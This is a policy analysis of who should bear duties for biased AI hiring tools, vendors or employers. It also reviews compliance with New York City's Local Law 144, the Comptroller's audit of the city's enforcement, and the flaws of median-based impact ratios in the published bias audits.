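An employer that learns its ranking tool disadvantages women usually cannot fix it, because the vendor controls the model. Some critics of deployer duties would therefore bind the vendor instead. Others would drop most audits and assessments and make whoever causes harm pay for it. Both groups can accept that deployers act in good faith, because an employer could follow every rule carefully and still be the wrong party to bind.

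### Why developers

The vendor of a hiring tool chose the training data, can run the tool on any résumé and keeps the test results. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) write in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that employers often receive only a high-level summary, although they bear the legal liability. They also write that under Local Law 144 a vendor can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. The employer then has to commission an audit of a tool whose workings neither it nor the auditor can inspect.

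There are also fewer developers than deployers to supervise. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite a count of more than 250 commercial AI tools for human-resources work. Even if that count misses many, an inspector could review the products much sooner than the thousands of employers that use them. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, makes the same point about concentrated industries in general. It also warns that where new firms can enter a market cheaply, rules that bind only the established ones may push customers towards less scrupulous sellers.

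The third argument is about cost. The American judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law could place the loss from an accident on the party best able to decide whether the accident is worth preventing. He called this party the cheapest cost avoider.

Suppose one vendor leases the same ranking tool to 500 employers, and a flaw in the training data makes it score women below equally qualified men. If each employer audits the tool for $20,000, the audits cost $10 million in total. The vendor can test it once for $200,000 and retrain the model for another $1 million, which helps applicants to all 500 employers. An employer can only work around the flaw, for example by interviewing further down the list. If that costs each employer $8,000, they spend another $4 million in total and the flaw stays in the tool. The vendor can deal with the problem for $1.2 million and the employers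 for $14 million, so the vendor is the cheapest cost avoider.

Suppose instead that the gap depends on the cut-off, as it did for the Manhattan employer, with an impact ratio of 0.9 at a score of 60 and 0.6 at 80. The vendor runs its test at 60 and reports 0.9. Four hundred customers use that cut-off and the other 100 use 80. For those 100 the report is misleading, and a manager who has read it has less reason to check the employer's own figures. If the higher cut-off does $50,000 of harm to applicants at each of the 100, the upstream test is still cheaper but misses $5 million of harm.

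The vendor could correct this mistake by testing both cut-offs, but other differences between customers would remain. *Mapping AI Policy* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that rules near the start of the supply chain suit harms that are recognisable without context and are imprecise for other harms. Biased hiring software can do both kinds of harm, so the case for binding only the vendor depends on how much of the gap comes from the product itself.

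People also disagree about who the cheapest avoider is. Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes that a securities firm using a general AI model is better placed than the developer to prevent violations, because the firm has its own compliance staff. When nobody can tell who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi says the law can put the loss on the "best briber", the party best able to find the cheapest avoider and pay it to act. In the first example, this is again the vendor. Each employer would rather contribute $2,400 to the $1.2 million test and repair than spend $28,000 acting alone, but all 500 employers would have to find one another and agree, while the vendor can add $2,400 to each bill.

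In *Neologisms Revisited*, a talk about his earlier work, Calabresi (2005) says that each of these approaches can succeed in theory and that which one works best is an empirical question.

### When a rule on users weakens the seller's effort

If the law requires only users to make a system safe, the seller may do less to make it safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for one use. The builder chooses a safety level first, the specialist can raise it, and they share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and raising safety by *x* costs *x*².

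If the two split the revenue evenly, the builder brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Each earns a profit of 0.1875. If a regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.4, the builder can stop investing, because the specialist must make up the difference in order to sell anything. Safety falls to 0.4, the builder's profit rises to 0.2 and the specialist's drops to 0.04. If the regulator instead requires the builder to reach 0.5 and the specialist to bring the total to 1, safety doubles from its level with no rule. Each firm earns 0.25, more than with no rule, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

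This is a strong argument against weak rules that bind only the downstream firm, but it applies only loosely to hiring. The specialist is more like a vendor that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model than like an employer. Local Law 144 also sets no minimum result that a vendor could leave its customers to meet. The effect would matter more if a law required employers to achieve an impact ratio of, say, 0.8.

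### Relying on liability

The second proposal is to repeal most process duties and rely on discrimination, consumer protection and negligence law. The venture capital firm a16z argues that audits, impact assessments and compelled disclosures take money and staff time that start-ups lack and their larger rivals have. It would rather apply existing law to harmful uses. An employer whose tool harms nobody would then pay nothing, whereas a yearly audit costs careful and careless employers the same. Supporters also expect liability to prevent harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes it as a direct financial incentive to find risks and test for them before release.

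Liability also requires legislators to know less. In Calabresi's account, lawmakers need the most knowledge to command or forbid particular conduct, less to judge fault afterwards, and even less to decide only who should bear the loss. A legislature that is unsure how to prevent biased hiring could leave the method to the firm that will have to pay for the harm. But Calabresi doubts that fault works well. If firms could judge the costs of accidents and precautions in advance, they would take the worthwhile precautions and courts would almost never find anyone at fault.

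Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between the two systems: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, how likely the firm is to escape a lawsuit, and what the system costs to run. In hiring, knowledge and running costs mostly favour liability, since firms know their own tools better than a city agency does and courts deal only with the cases people bring. Ability to pay varies, because a national retailer can cover a large judgment and a start-up vendor might go bankrupt. Liability's weakness in hiring is that firms may escape a lawsuit.

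A woman whom the Manhattan employer did not interview would have to suspect that software scored her before she could bring a discrimination claim over the tool's effects, and Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which some candidates did not know that software was involved. She would also need the selection rates for men and women, which are in the employer's records and which she would normally see only after suing. Rates of 15% for women and 25% for men fall below the four-fifths line, so the employer would have to justify its procedure as job-related and necessary for the business.

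A negligence claim requires more proof. The applicant must show that a firm failed to take reasonable care and that she lost the interview as a result, which means showing that a sound tool would have ranked her higher. Consumer law is a poor fit for her because she bought nothing. It better suits an employer whose vendor falsely advertised the tool as unbiased.

She may also have to separate several firms' contributions. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives an example in which one company supplies the data, a second trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. The paper proposes shifting the burden of proof, so that a company must show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have lowered the risk. It suggests dividing liability as the US superfund regime does for cleaning up contaminated sites, where each contributor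 owes its share unless it can prove otherwise. These changes would help a plaintiff who has reached court, but not an applicant who never learned about the software.

Suppose the high cut-off kept 40 women from getting interviews worth $5,000 each on average, a total harm of $200,000. If one woman in ten finds out that software scored her, and one in five of those sues and wins, the employer expects to pay $4,000. Lowering the cut-off would cost $8,000, so the employer leaves it in place. If a notice duty raises the share who find out to one in two, the expected payout rises to $20,000 and the employer lowers the cut-off. A class action could have a similar effect, because one informed applicant can sue on behalf of the other 39.

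So liability seems to need at least one process duty, to give notice, and probably another, to keep records. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows more broadly that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone when, as in the model, regulators know too little about risks and injurers sometimes escape suit or cannot pay. *Mapping AI Policy* adds that people who cannot afford a lawyer, and groups whose individual losses are too small to justify a case, may go uncompensated even where liability works well for richer plaintiffs.

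### When either firm could have prevented the harm

Liability also has a problem even if every victim sues, because the parties who could prevent a harm may not know in advance which of them will be liable. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, study accidents that either of two parties could prevent alone. A court assigns the loss to whichever party had the lower cost of prevention, but neither knows the other's cost beforehand.

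Suppose a fault will cause job applicants $100,000 of harm unless the employer or the vendor prevents it, and whichever could have prevented it at lower cost is liable. Each knows its own cost of prevention and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000. The employer's cost is $60,000. It sees a 40% chance that the vendor's cost is higher, so its expected liability from doing nothing is $40,000. The vendor's cost is $70,000, and its expected liability is $30,000. Both expect to lose less by doing nothing, so neither acts, and applicants suffer $100,000 of harm that the employer could have prevented for $60,000.

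Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that fines can avoid this problem, because a firm is fined for breaking a rule whether or not harm follows, and so cannot count on the other firm's caution to spare it. They assume an ideal regulator and set aside problems such as industry influence. Their result covers only faults that either firm could fix alone. If a fix requires both retraining the model and changing the cut-off, neither firm can rely on the other's precautions in place of its own.

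Making the developer liable does not guarantee a safer product either. In one theoretical scenario in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the provider of the underlying AI model becomes liable for accidents and recovers the cost through higher fees, but no firm changes its investment in safety. Insurers might counteract this. According to a review on Jotwell, the law professor Catherine Sharkey expects liability insurers to pool information about risks across their policyholders when they set premiums. An insurer that covered 200 of the vendor's customers might notice a pattern that none of them could see alone.

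### Sharing the duties

Many scholars would divide responsibility between developers and deployers. Under the usual scheme, the developer must test and document the tool, the deployer must monitor its use, and courts split the fault if someone is harmed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, while leaving the regulated user primarily responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supports dividing responsibility with an economic argument from Shavell's work that, when several parties can each reduce a harm, one that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in doing so.

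If the vendor with 500 customers spends $300,000 testing a range of cut-offs and sends every customer the results, each employer can compare its own selection rates with the vendor's figures for $500, or $250,000 in total. If 50 of them find a mismatch and commission full audits, those cost another $1 million. The whole process costs $1.55 million, against $10 million for auditing every employer, and the comparison can reveal local problems that the vendor's test misses. The saving depends on the vendor sharing honest results and on employers making the comparison.

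Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, suggest making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their walls, partly because medical AI performs differently from place to place. But they would shift liability to the developer if it withheld information that the hospital needed to adapt and monitor the system. Under a similar rule in hiring, a vendor that cited trade secrets to block an audit would take on the employer's legal risk. This seems the most promising way to share liability, because the vendor, rather than the applicant, bears the consequences of the vendor's secrecy.

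The danger is that each firm blames the other. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a résumé parser, which turns résumés into structured data. It works without bias on its own but contributes to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. For example, the parser might leave career breaks blank, the ranking model might treat blanks as missing experience, and the employer's cut-off might then exclude many mothers. Each firm could truthfully say that its part worked as designed. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all of them cooperated. They base this on a review of literature and legal texts rather than an attempted joint audit, so their work does not show that such an audit would fail.

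Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers and found that building systems from modules can spread responsibility thinly, because people take responsibility only for the parts they directly control, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which summarizes their study. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) separates four responses to harm: stopping, correcting, compensating for and preventing it. Dividing fault in court settles only the compensation, so someone must still retrain the model and warn its other customers.

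How liability is divided also matters to the victim. Suppose a court awards a job applicant $100,000, finding the employer 60% at fault and the vendor 40%, and the vendor is bankrupt. If each firm owes only its share, as under Colorado's new statute, she collects $60,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from the employer, which then bears the vendor's share. That is fairer to the applicant but less fair to the employer, and it gives employers a reason to avoid vendors that could not pay.

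### What the disagreement depends on

The dispute between these positions comes down to five questions that evidence could help to answer.

1. Do deployers comply? If most covered employers skip their duties, a rule for a few hundred vendors looks more practical. But if they skip them because nobody checks, the same regulator might neglect the vendors as well.

2. Does the required work measure the real risk? Audits of one tool at many employers would show whether a single upstream test is enough.

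3. Do the duties last politically? Duties that thousands of businesses must bear may attract more opposition than duties on a few software firms, and a law that a legislature repeals before it takes effect protects nobody. Developers lobby too, however, and have more at stake individually.

4. Can users act on what they find? An employer that can change its cut-off, switch vendors or demand a repair can make use of a bad result. One that can do none of these has paid for a document.

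5. Do developer duties or lawsuits do better? Relevant evidence would include the changes that vendors made after Britain's data-protection regulator audited recruitment tools, and what applicants gain from suing the hiring-software firm Workday. Lawsuits or direct supervision would have to change more tools, or compensate more people, than deployer duties do for a similar cost.

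## How many New York employers complied, and who checked

New York City is the only place where researchers can count how many employers have carried out such deployer duties, and two groups have tried. The first found audits from 18 of 391 employers in late 2023. The second had found 31 organisations posting audits by November 2024. Those numbers are small for a city of New York's size, but they don't show how many employers broke the law, because Local Law 144 covers only some hiring software and each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered.

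### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its accompanying rules set detailed conditions for the yearly audit, the published summary and the notice to applicants. The employer must post the summary on its website before it uses the tool, along with the date that use began. The summary gives the number of applicants in each sex and race group, how often the tool selected them or scored them above the median, and the resulting impact ratios. It must stay online until six months after the employer last uses the tool.

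The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop or use the tool. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

The employer must give the notice at least ten business days before it uses the tool and state which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. One general statement on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but under the city's rules the employer does not have to provide one. An applicant who objects to the software may have to apply elsewhere.

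Because the audit has no pass mark, an employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.3 complies as fully as one that posts 1.0.

A first violation costs up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a new violation, as does a failure to give notice. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. An employer that expected to pay that much if caught would buy a $20,000 audit if it saw a 4% chance of being caught. The employer in the earlier example, which expected an audit to cost it $120,000, mostly in lawsuits, would need to see a chance of about 22%. The fines are large enough on paper to matter, and their effect depends mainly on how likely the city is to impose them.

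### How two employers with the same tool can differ

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection turned the law's phrase "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" into a three-part test. An employer meets it by doing any one of the following:

1. relying solely on the tool's score, ranking or other simple output;
2. using that output alongside other criteria and giving it more weight than any other;
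3. using the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

The Manhattan employer that interviews everyone who scores at least 80, and nobody else, meets the first part. Suppose two other employers lease the same tool and combine its score with a recruiter's rating and a mark for experience. The first weights the score at 40% and the other two factors at 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second weights the score at 30% and the other factors at 35% each, so it needs an audit only if it lets the score overrule its recruiters. An employer that weighted the score and a recruiter's rating at 50% each would also fall outside the second part, because the score doesn't outweigh the rating.

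A criterion with a small weight can still have a large influence. Suppose the second employer's recruiters rate nearly everyone between 68 and 72 out of 100, and experience marks run from 88 to 92, while the software's scores run from 20 to 95. The software can then move an applicant's total by up to 22.5 points, and each of the other criteria by only 1.4. The software decides almost every interview, yet it counts as the least important of the three criteria under the law. A woman who applied to both employers would be protected by a published audit at only one, although the same model scored her résumé at both.

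Employers can also fall outside the law in other ways. It covers only programs in which the computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their importance, so a program in which a manager sets the points by hand (ten for a degree, five for each year of experience) is exempt, however much the employer relies on it. The law also doesn't cover software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite, because a "candidate" is someone who has already applied for a specific job. The job must have a link to an office in the city. Having people make the final choice doesn't exempt an employer, because screening at any stage counts.

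A narrow test is defensible because it spares employers that barely consult their software the cost of an audit and encourages others to rely on software less. It also emerged from a long dispute. The department revised its first proposal, from September 2022, to give the definition "greater focus", and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found industry lobbying helped to shape the result.

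Firms normally judge for themselves whether a rule applies to them. Here, though, the employer does not have to tell anyone what it decided or why, and the answer depends on facts about its internal hiring process. An outsider could know exactly which software the employer leases and still not know whether the law applies.

### The first count

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audits and notices as job applicants would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers had drawn the 391 employers at random from a list of 511. The list consisted mostly of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates, but it also included leading internship providers and employers whose audits the researchers had found in a pilot search that summer.

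The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed, and found two more audits this way. The final count was 18 audits (5% of employers) and 13 notices (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both.

These rates don't describe the city as a whole. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and it deliberately included some employers that had already posted audits, which probably pushes the figures up. Two things push them down. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants, and they may have missed documents that were hard to find. Students often gave up after clicking through 17 pages looking for a notice or 19 looking for an audit. Only 31% of the documents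 they flagged as possible audits were bias audits. Even trained searchers confused the required documents with the privacy notices, diversity reports and financial audits that large employers also post.

The 5% is a rough estimate of how many of these employers published an audit that a determined applicant could find. It is not a compliance rate, because we don't know how many of them the law covers. If 10% of the 267 employers with city jobs used a covered tool, about half of those had posted an audit. If 60% did, fewer than one in ten had. Gerchick and colleagues cite an industry report that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. That figure doesn't show how many use a covered tool, because tracking software often has scoring features that an employer may leave switched off or give little weight.

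### Seven reasons for silence

The researchers call this situation null compliance. Outsiders cannot tell from it whether a particular employer is breaking the law. The researchers list seven possible reasons why a search might find nothing, some innocent and others breaches. The table compares each reason with the law's text.

| Why a search finds nothing | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
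| It uses a tool and has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit and withholds the result to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It has an audit and sends its notices by email or post | Not for the notice, but the audit summary must still be online |
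| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, since the rules require a "clear and conspicuous" place |

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. This is some evidence that the third reason, and perhaps the first, is common. But only a small minority of employers replied, and an employer that knew it was breaking the law would have had little reason to do so.

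The fifth reason also applies in some cases. In interviews for a companion study, several audit providers said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. *Null Compliance* also describes an employer that took its audit down before the students began searching. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have hidden a bad result, which would fit the incentive not to know, or it may have stopped using the tool in New York. It did not reply when the researchers asked.

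A few employers responded in ways that fit none of the seven. One posted an audit under a long disclaimer saying that its tool did not meet the legal definition. Others posted statements that they did not rely solely on software, apparently believing that this exempted them, but the law also covers employers that give the score more weight than any other factor. Some employers like the first may have had no duty to post an audit, so the number of posted audits may overstate compliance.

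### The second count

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer. The six researchers, several of them at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) or in universities, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, from 31 organisations. Some were vendors posting audits of their own products, so fewer than 31 employers had posted one. About 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies, had an audit.

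Sixteen months after enforcement began, a far more thorough search found only a few more organisations than the students had. The two counts used different methods, so they can't show a trend, but they make it unlikely that the first count was low only because employers needed more time to find an auditor. By late 2024 at least 11 firms were carrying out these audits, and an employer that wanted one could have bought it.

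The law requires a new audit every year, but of the 25 reports from 2023 that the researchers found, only 13 were followed by one in 2024. This is better evidence of non-compliance than the low totals, because each of these employers or vendors had already acted as if the law applied. But it may overstate non-compliance, because an audit from December 2023 was not yet due for renewal when the search ended, and an employer that had stopped using its tool did not need a new one. Some organisations also posted the new report at the same web address, replacing the old one, and one report disappeared from its website before the researchers had saved a copy. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so anyone checking last year's audit has to rely on someone having saved a copy.

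Even the posted reports were often incomplete. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. Leaving it out probably harmed no applicant, but without it an outsider cannot check whether an employer used its tool for months before anyone audited it.

### Employers that stopped using their tools

One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, in order to comply with the law. The researchers treat this as some evidence that the law is working, and think the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them.

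The only evidence that employers dropped AI tools is one employer's account of itself, and nobody has counted how many others dropped theirs. An employer that drops a tool usually leaves no public record of doing so, so outsiders can't tell it apart from one that never had a tool or one that is ignoring the law.

Whether dropping a tool counts as success depends on what replaces it. The Manhattan employer's tool gave an impact ratio of 0.6. If its recruiters went back to reading résumés themselves and interviewed 25% of the men and 20% of the women, the ratio would rise to 0.8 and applicants would be better off. If they interviewed the same share of men but only 12.5% of the women, it would fall to 0.5. The employer would not have to publish either ratio.

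An employer can also leave the law's scope and keep its software. It could cut the weight of the score from 40% to 30%, as in the example above, and interview nearly the same people. That would be an unusual form of paper compliance, because the employer would change a description of its process and produce no other documents.

The employer that replied to the researchers presumably kept using its tools for jobs in other cities. If so, applicants there gained nothing, and the vendor lost only part of one customer's business. An employer that switches the product off in New York puts less pressure on the vendor than one that demands a fairer version. Dropping a tool is a success if the employer found a problem it couldn't fix, but it is hard to call it one if the employer only wanted to avoid publishing a number.

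### What the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published an audit of how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary for clients, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

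The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and identified one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these involved the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

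The 17 are potential breaches that no tribunal has ruled on, and one company may account for several. Even so, such a large difference in findings from the same documents suggests that the department had not read them closely. DLA Piper reports that the department did not use its formal enforcement workbook for such reviews or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, though it could have done both.

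How the department chose companies to check matters at least as much as what it found. It took its 32 names from publications by Cornell researchers and the ACLU, so it checked only employers that outsiders had already found because they had posted an audit. The list left out the employers most likely to be breaking the law, those that used a covered tool and posted nothing. The auditors searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that make or use hiring software, leads the department did not routinely follow.

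The department relied on complaints and received two about automated hiring tools during the audit period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. To see why there were so few, the auditors called the city's 311 helpline posing as members of the public with a complaint. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

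Lost calls can explain only part of the shortage of complaints. If real complaints went astray at the same rate, two recorded complaints would suggest about eight attempts in two years, still almost none. Many applicants never learn that software scored them. In its guidance, the City of New York asks those who do suspect it and want to complain for the name and type of the tool, details of the job and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant whose employer gave no notice, the breach that most needs reporting, would struggle to name the tool.

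In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route and track complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up ways of finding violations without them. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified, though it said it might look at some.

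The department's first point is weak because it had examined only companies that had published an audit, so it could hardly have found evidence about the rest. It was in the same position as the students, except that it could have asked the companies. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that it may act without a complaint, and nothing in the text of the law requires a complaint before the department can bring a case. The auditors' reading seems better, and the department's reply, as Timko and Schmidt report it, defended the reliance on complaints by citing money and staff rather than a lack of legal power.

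The point about resources is stronger. An agency that also polices wages, scheduling and consumer fraud has to set priorities, and it might understandably leave a missing audit with no known victim until later. By mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's auditors described such actions as rare and poorly documented. An employer deciding in 2024 whether to spend $20,000 on an audit had good reason to think the chance of a fine was well below 4%.

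### Enforcement in 2026

The department has had a new commissioner since early 2026, Samuel Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has increased the department's budget and staff, and it now has a research division for investigations that depend on data. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools and prepare for a call from the department. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, which would let the department see how an employer weighs its scores.

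Levine has said that the city's approach to AI will rest on enforcing the laws it already has, as The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate, but it is less clear how far the city's new enforcement effort extends to it. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Fiscal Year 2027 Executive Budget Hearing* testimony includes a $1.5 million settlement with Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees over workers' schedules, one of more than $875,000 with the delivery company HungryPanda over fees to restaurants, and almost $1 million won for people whom three employment agencies had exploited. These cases show that the department is willing to pursue employers and employment agencies for money, but they all arose from other kinds of wrongdoing. A published penalty for a missing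 bias audit would be much more direct evidence that employers now face a real risk under Local Law 144.

A City Council bill introduced after the Comptroller's audit would create an office to run an online complaint portal, inform the public and recommend enforcement actions. The office should help with misrouted complaints. It would do less for applicants who don't know that software scored them, unless it also searches for employers itself.

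The other is the POWER Act, which the mayor announced on 6 October and which was still pending in mid-November. It would let workers, consumers, small businesses and nonprofit groups sue companies over unfair business practices, instead of mostly having to rely on a government agency as they do now, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act Allowing New Yorkers to Sue* (2026). Local Law 144 doesn't limit applicants' other legal claims, but it gives them no right to sue over a missing audit or notice.

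It is uncertain whether the POWER Act would change that. The mayor's examples are tenants suing landlords, taxi drivers suing lenders and students suing for-profit schools. The city's consumer law mainly covers sales, leases and loans, and a job applicant has bought nothing. If the final text did cover Local Law 144, its most useful provision would let nonprofit groups sue on the public's behalf without first finding an applicant who knew about the software. Once a case began, the employer could have to hand over records showing how it used the score. But a plaintiff needs grounds to sue, and a missing audit is weak grounds when the employer may have no duty to publish one.

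### Weak enforcement or a scope that employers decide

The city should spend more on inspectors if employers stay silent because nobody checks. But if they stay silent because the three-part test excludes them, more inspectors would mostly confirm that they are within the law, and the council would have to change the definition.

The lapses among employers that did post audits suggest that enforcement was weak. About half of the 2023 reports had no visible successor, few employers posted both documents, and the auditors found at least 17 potential problems where the department had found one. The definition of a covered tool doesn't easily explain these failures, since these employers had mostly accepted that the law applied to them. Some may have changed how they used their tools between years, but it would be surprising if nearly half had.

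The law's definition is a more likely reason than weak enforcement that the other employers posted nothing. Posting was already rare in autumn 2023, less than four months after enforcement began, when employers could not yet have seen how little the department would do. They might have guessed, but fear of a new law is usually greatest at the start. Nearly all the employers that gave the researchers a reason said the law didn't apply to them.

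The two explanations also reinforce each other. An employer can safely claim to be outside the law when nobody will examine the claim. Examining it is expensive for the department because the software alone doesn't show whether the law applies. An inspector has to use interviews and hiring records at each employer to learn how recruiters combine the score with everything else. *Null Compliance* recommends a rule covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, which would let an inspector settle the question by looking at the product. Both employers in the earlier example would then need an audit. So would some that hardly look at their software's output, and they could fairly complain about the cost.

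A small investigation could show which explanation matters more. The department could pick 50 large employers at random from those that advertise jobs in the city and have posted nothing, and require each to show how it uses its hiring software. If five were using a covered tool, the true share among all such employers would probably be between 3% and 22%, and most of them would be acting lawfully. If 20 were, the range would be about 26% to 55%, and the city would have found many violations. Repeating the search by Gerchick and colleagues in 2027 would also help. If posted audits rose markedly after a year or two of tougher enforcement, with the definition unchanged, that would suggest many employers had been covered all along.

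In its reply to the Comptroller, the department declined to look for violations this way. Levine has since taken over, and the department now has more staff to do it.

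## What the published bias audits measure

Even if the city made every covered employer post an audit, applicants would benefit only if the audits could detect the unfairness they face. The published audits include figures that outsiders could not see before, and about half of them show at least one group doing much worse than another. But the city's method can miss large gaps, and an employer can comply fully with an audit that includes almost none of its own data.

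### Selection rates and scoring rates

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the audit calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), with one method for tools that select people and another for tools that score them.

For a selection tool, the auditor compares the share of each group that advances. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.8, exactly at the four-fifths threshold. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic groups and for 14 combinations of sex and race, such as Asian women, so a full audit has 23 ratios, including the two for men and women.

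For a scoring tool, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants, then calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group scoring rate. The calculation does not use the employer's actual cut-off.

### How the median can mislead

Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The employer would publish an impact ratio of 1.0, even if it interviewed only the 20 people with the highest scores and 16 of them were men. In that case, 16% of the men and 4% of the women would get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

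The Manhattan employer could end up in a similar position. Its ratio is 0.6 at its cut-off of 80 but about 0.9 at the median score, which is just below 60 because 480 of its 1,000 applicants scored at least 60. If its auditor treats the software as a scoring tool, the employer will publish the higher figure.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, a paper from the auditing firm Holistic AI, show how far the published ratio can differ from the ratio of selection rates at a given cut-off. In one of their examples, two groups have the same average score of 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14 points, a cut-off of 60 admits about 5% of the clustered group and 24% of the spread-out group, a ratio of 0.2. A cut-off of 40 admits 95% and 76%, which puts the spread-out group at a disadvantage instead. The published ratio would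 be 1.0 in both cases, because half of each group scores above the median.

The researchers also looked at 77,460 real candidates whom a recruitment company had scored from 0 to 100 with ten models. The company used 50 as its pass mark. For each model, the researchers compared the ratios at the pass mark with the ratios at the median, once for sex and once for ethnicity. In 16 of the 20 comparisons, both methods produced the same result under the four-fifths rule. In three, a group fell below 0.8 at the pass mark but not at the median, and in one the reverse happened. For one model, the ratio for candidates of two or more races was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the pass mark.

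The median therefore did fairly well on this company's data. This was an easy test, though, because a pass mark in the middle of the scale is probably not far from the median. An employer that interviews the top 5% of applicants has a cutoff much further from it.

The city's first draft of the rule was worse because it compared average scores. For the model just described, that method would have given Black candidates a ratio of 0.84, compared with 0.72 using the median and 0.70 using the actual pass mark.

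Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other gives the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For Black candidates under the same model, the ratio met that threshold at only 33% of cut-offs. They add that when an employer's cut-off is known, the auditor should use it. This seems the best fix for an employer auditing its own hiring. The median has a practical advantage for vendors, since an auditor can calculate it for a tool whose customers use different cut-offs.

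### What 116 audits contain

The 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected cover tools from 22 vendors. Three of the 11 auditors (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half of the reports. A report can contain several audits, because each audit covers one tool used for one kind of job.

| What the researchers found | How common |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
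| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits |
| Sex or race missing for some applicants | 83% of audits |
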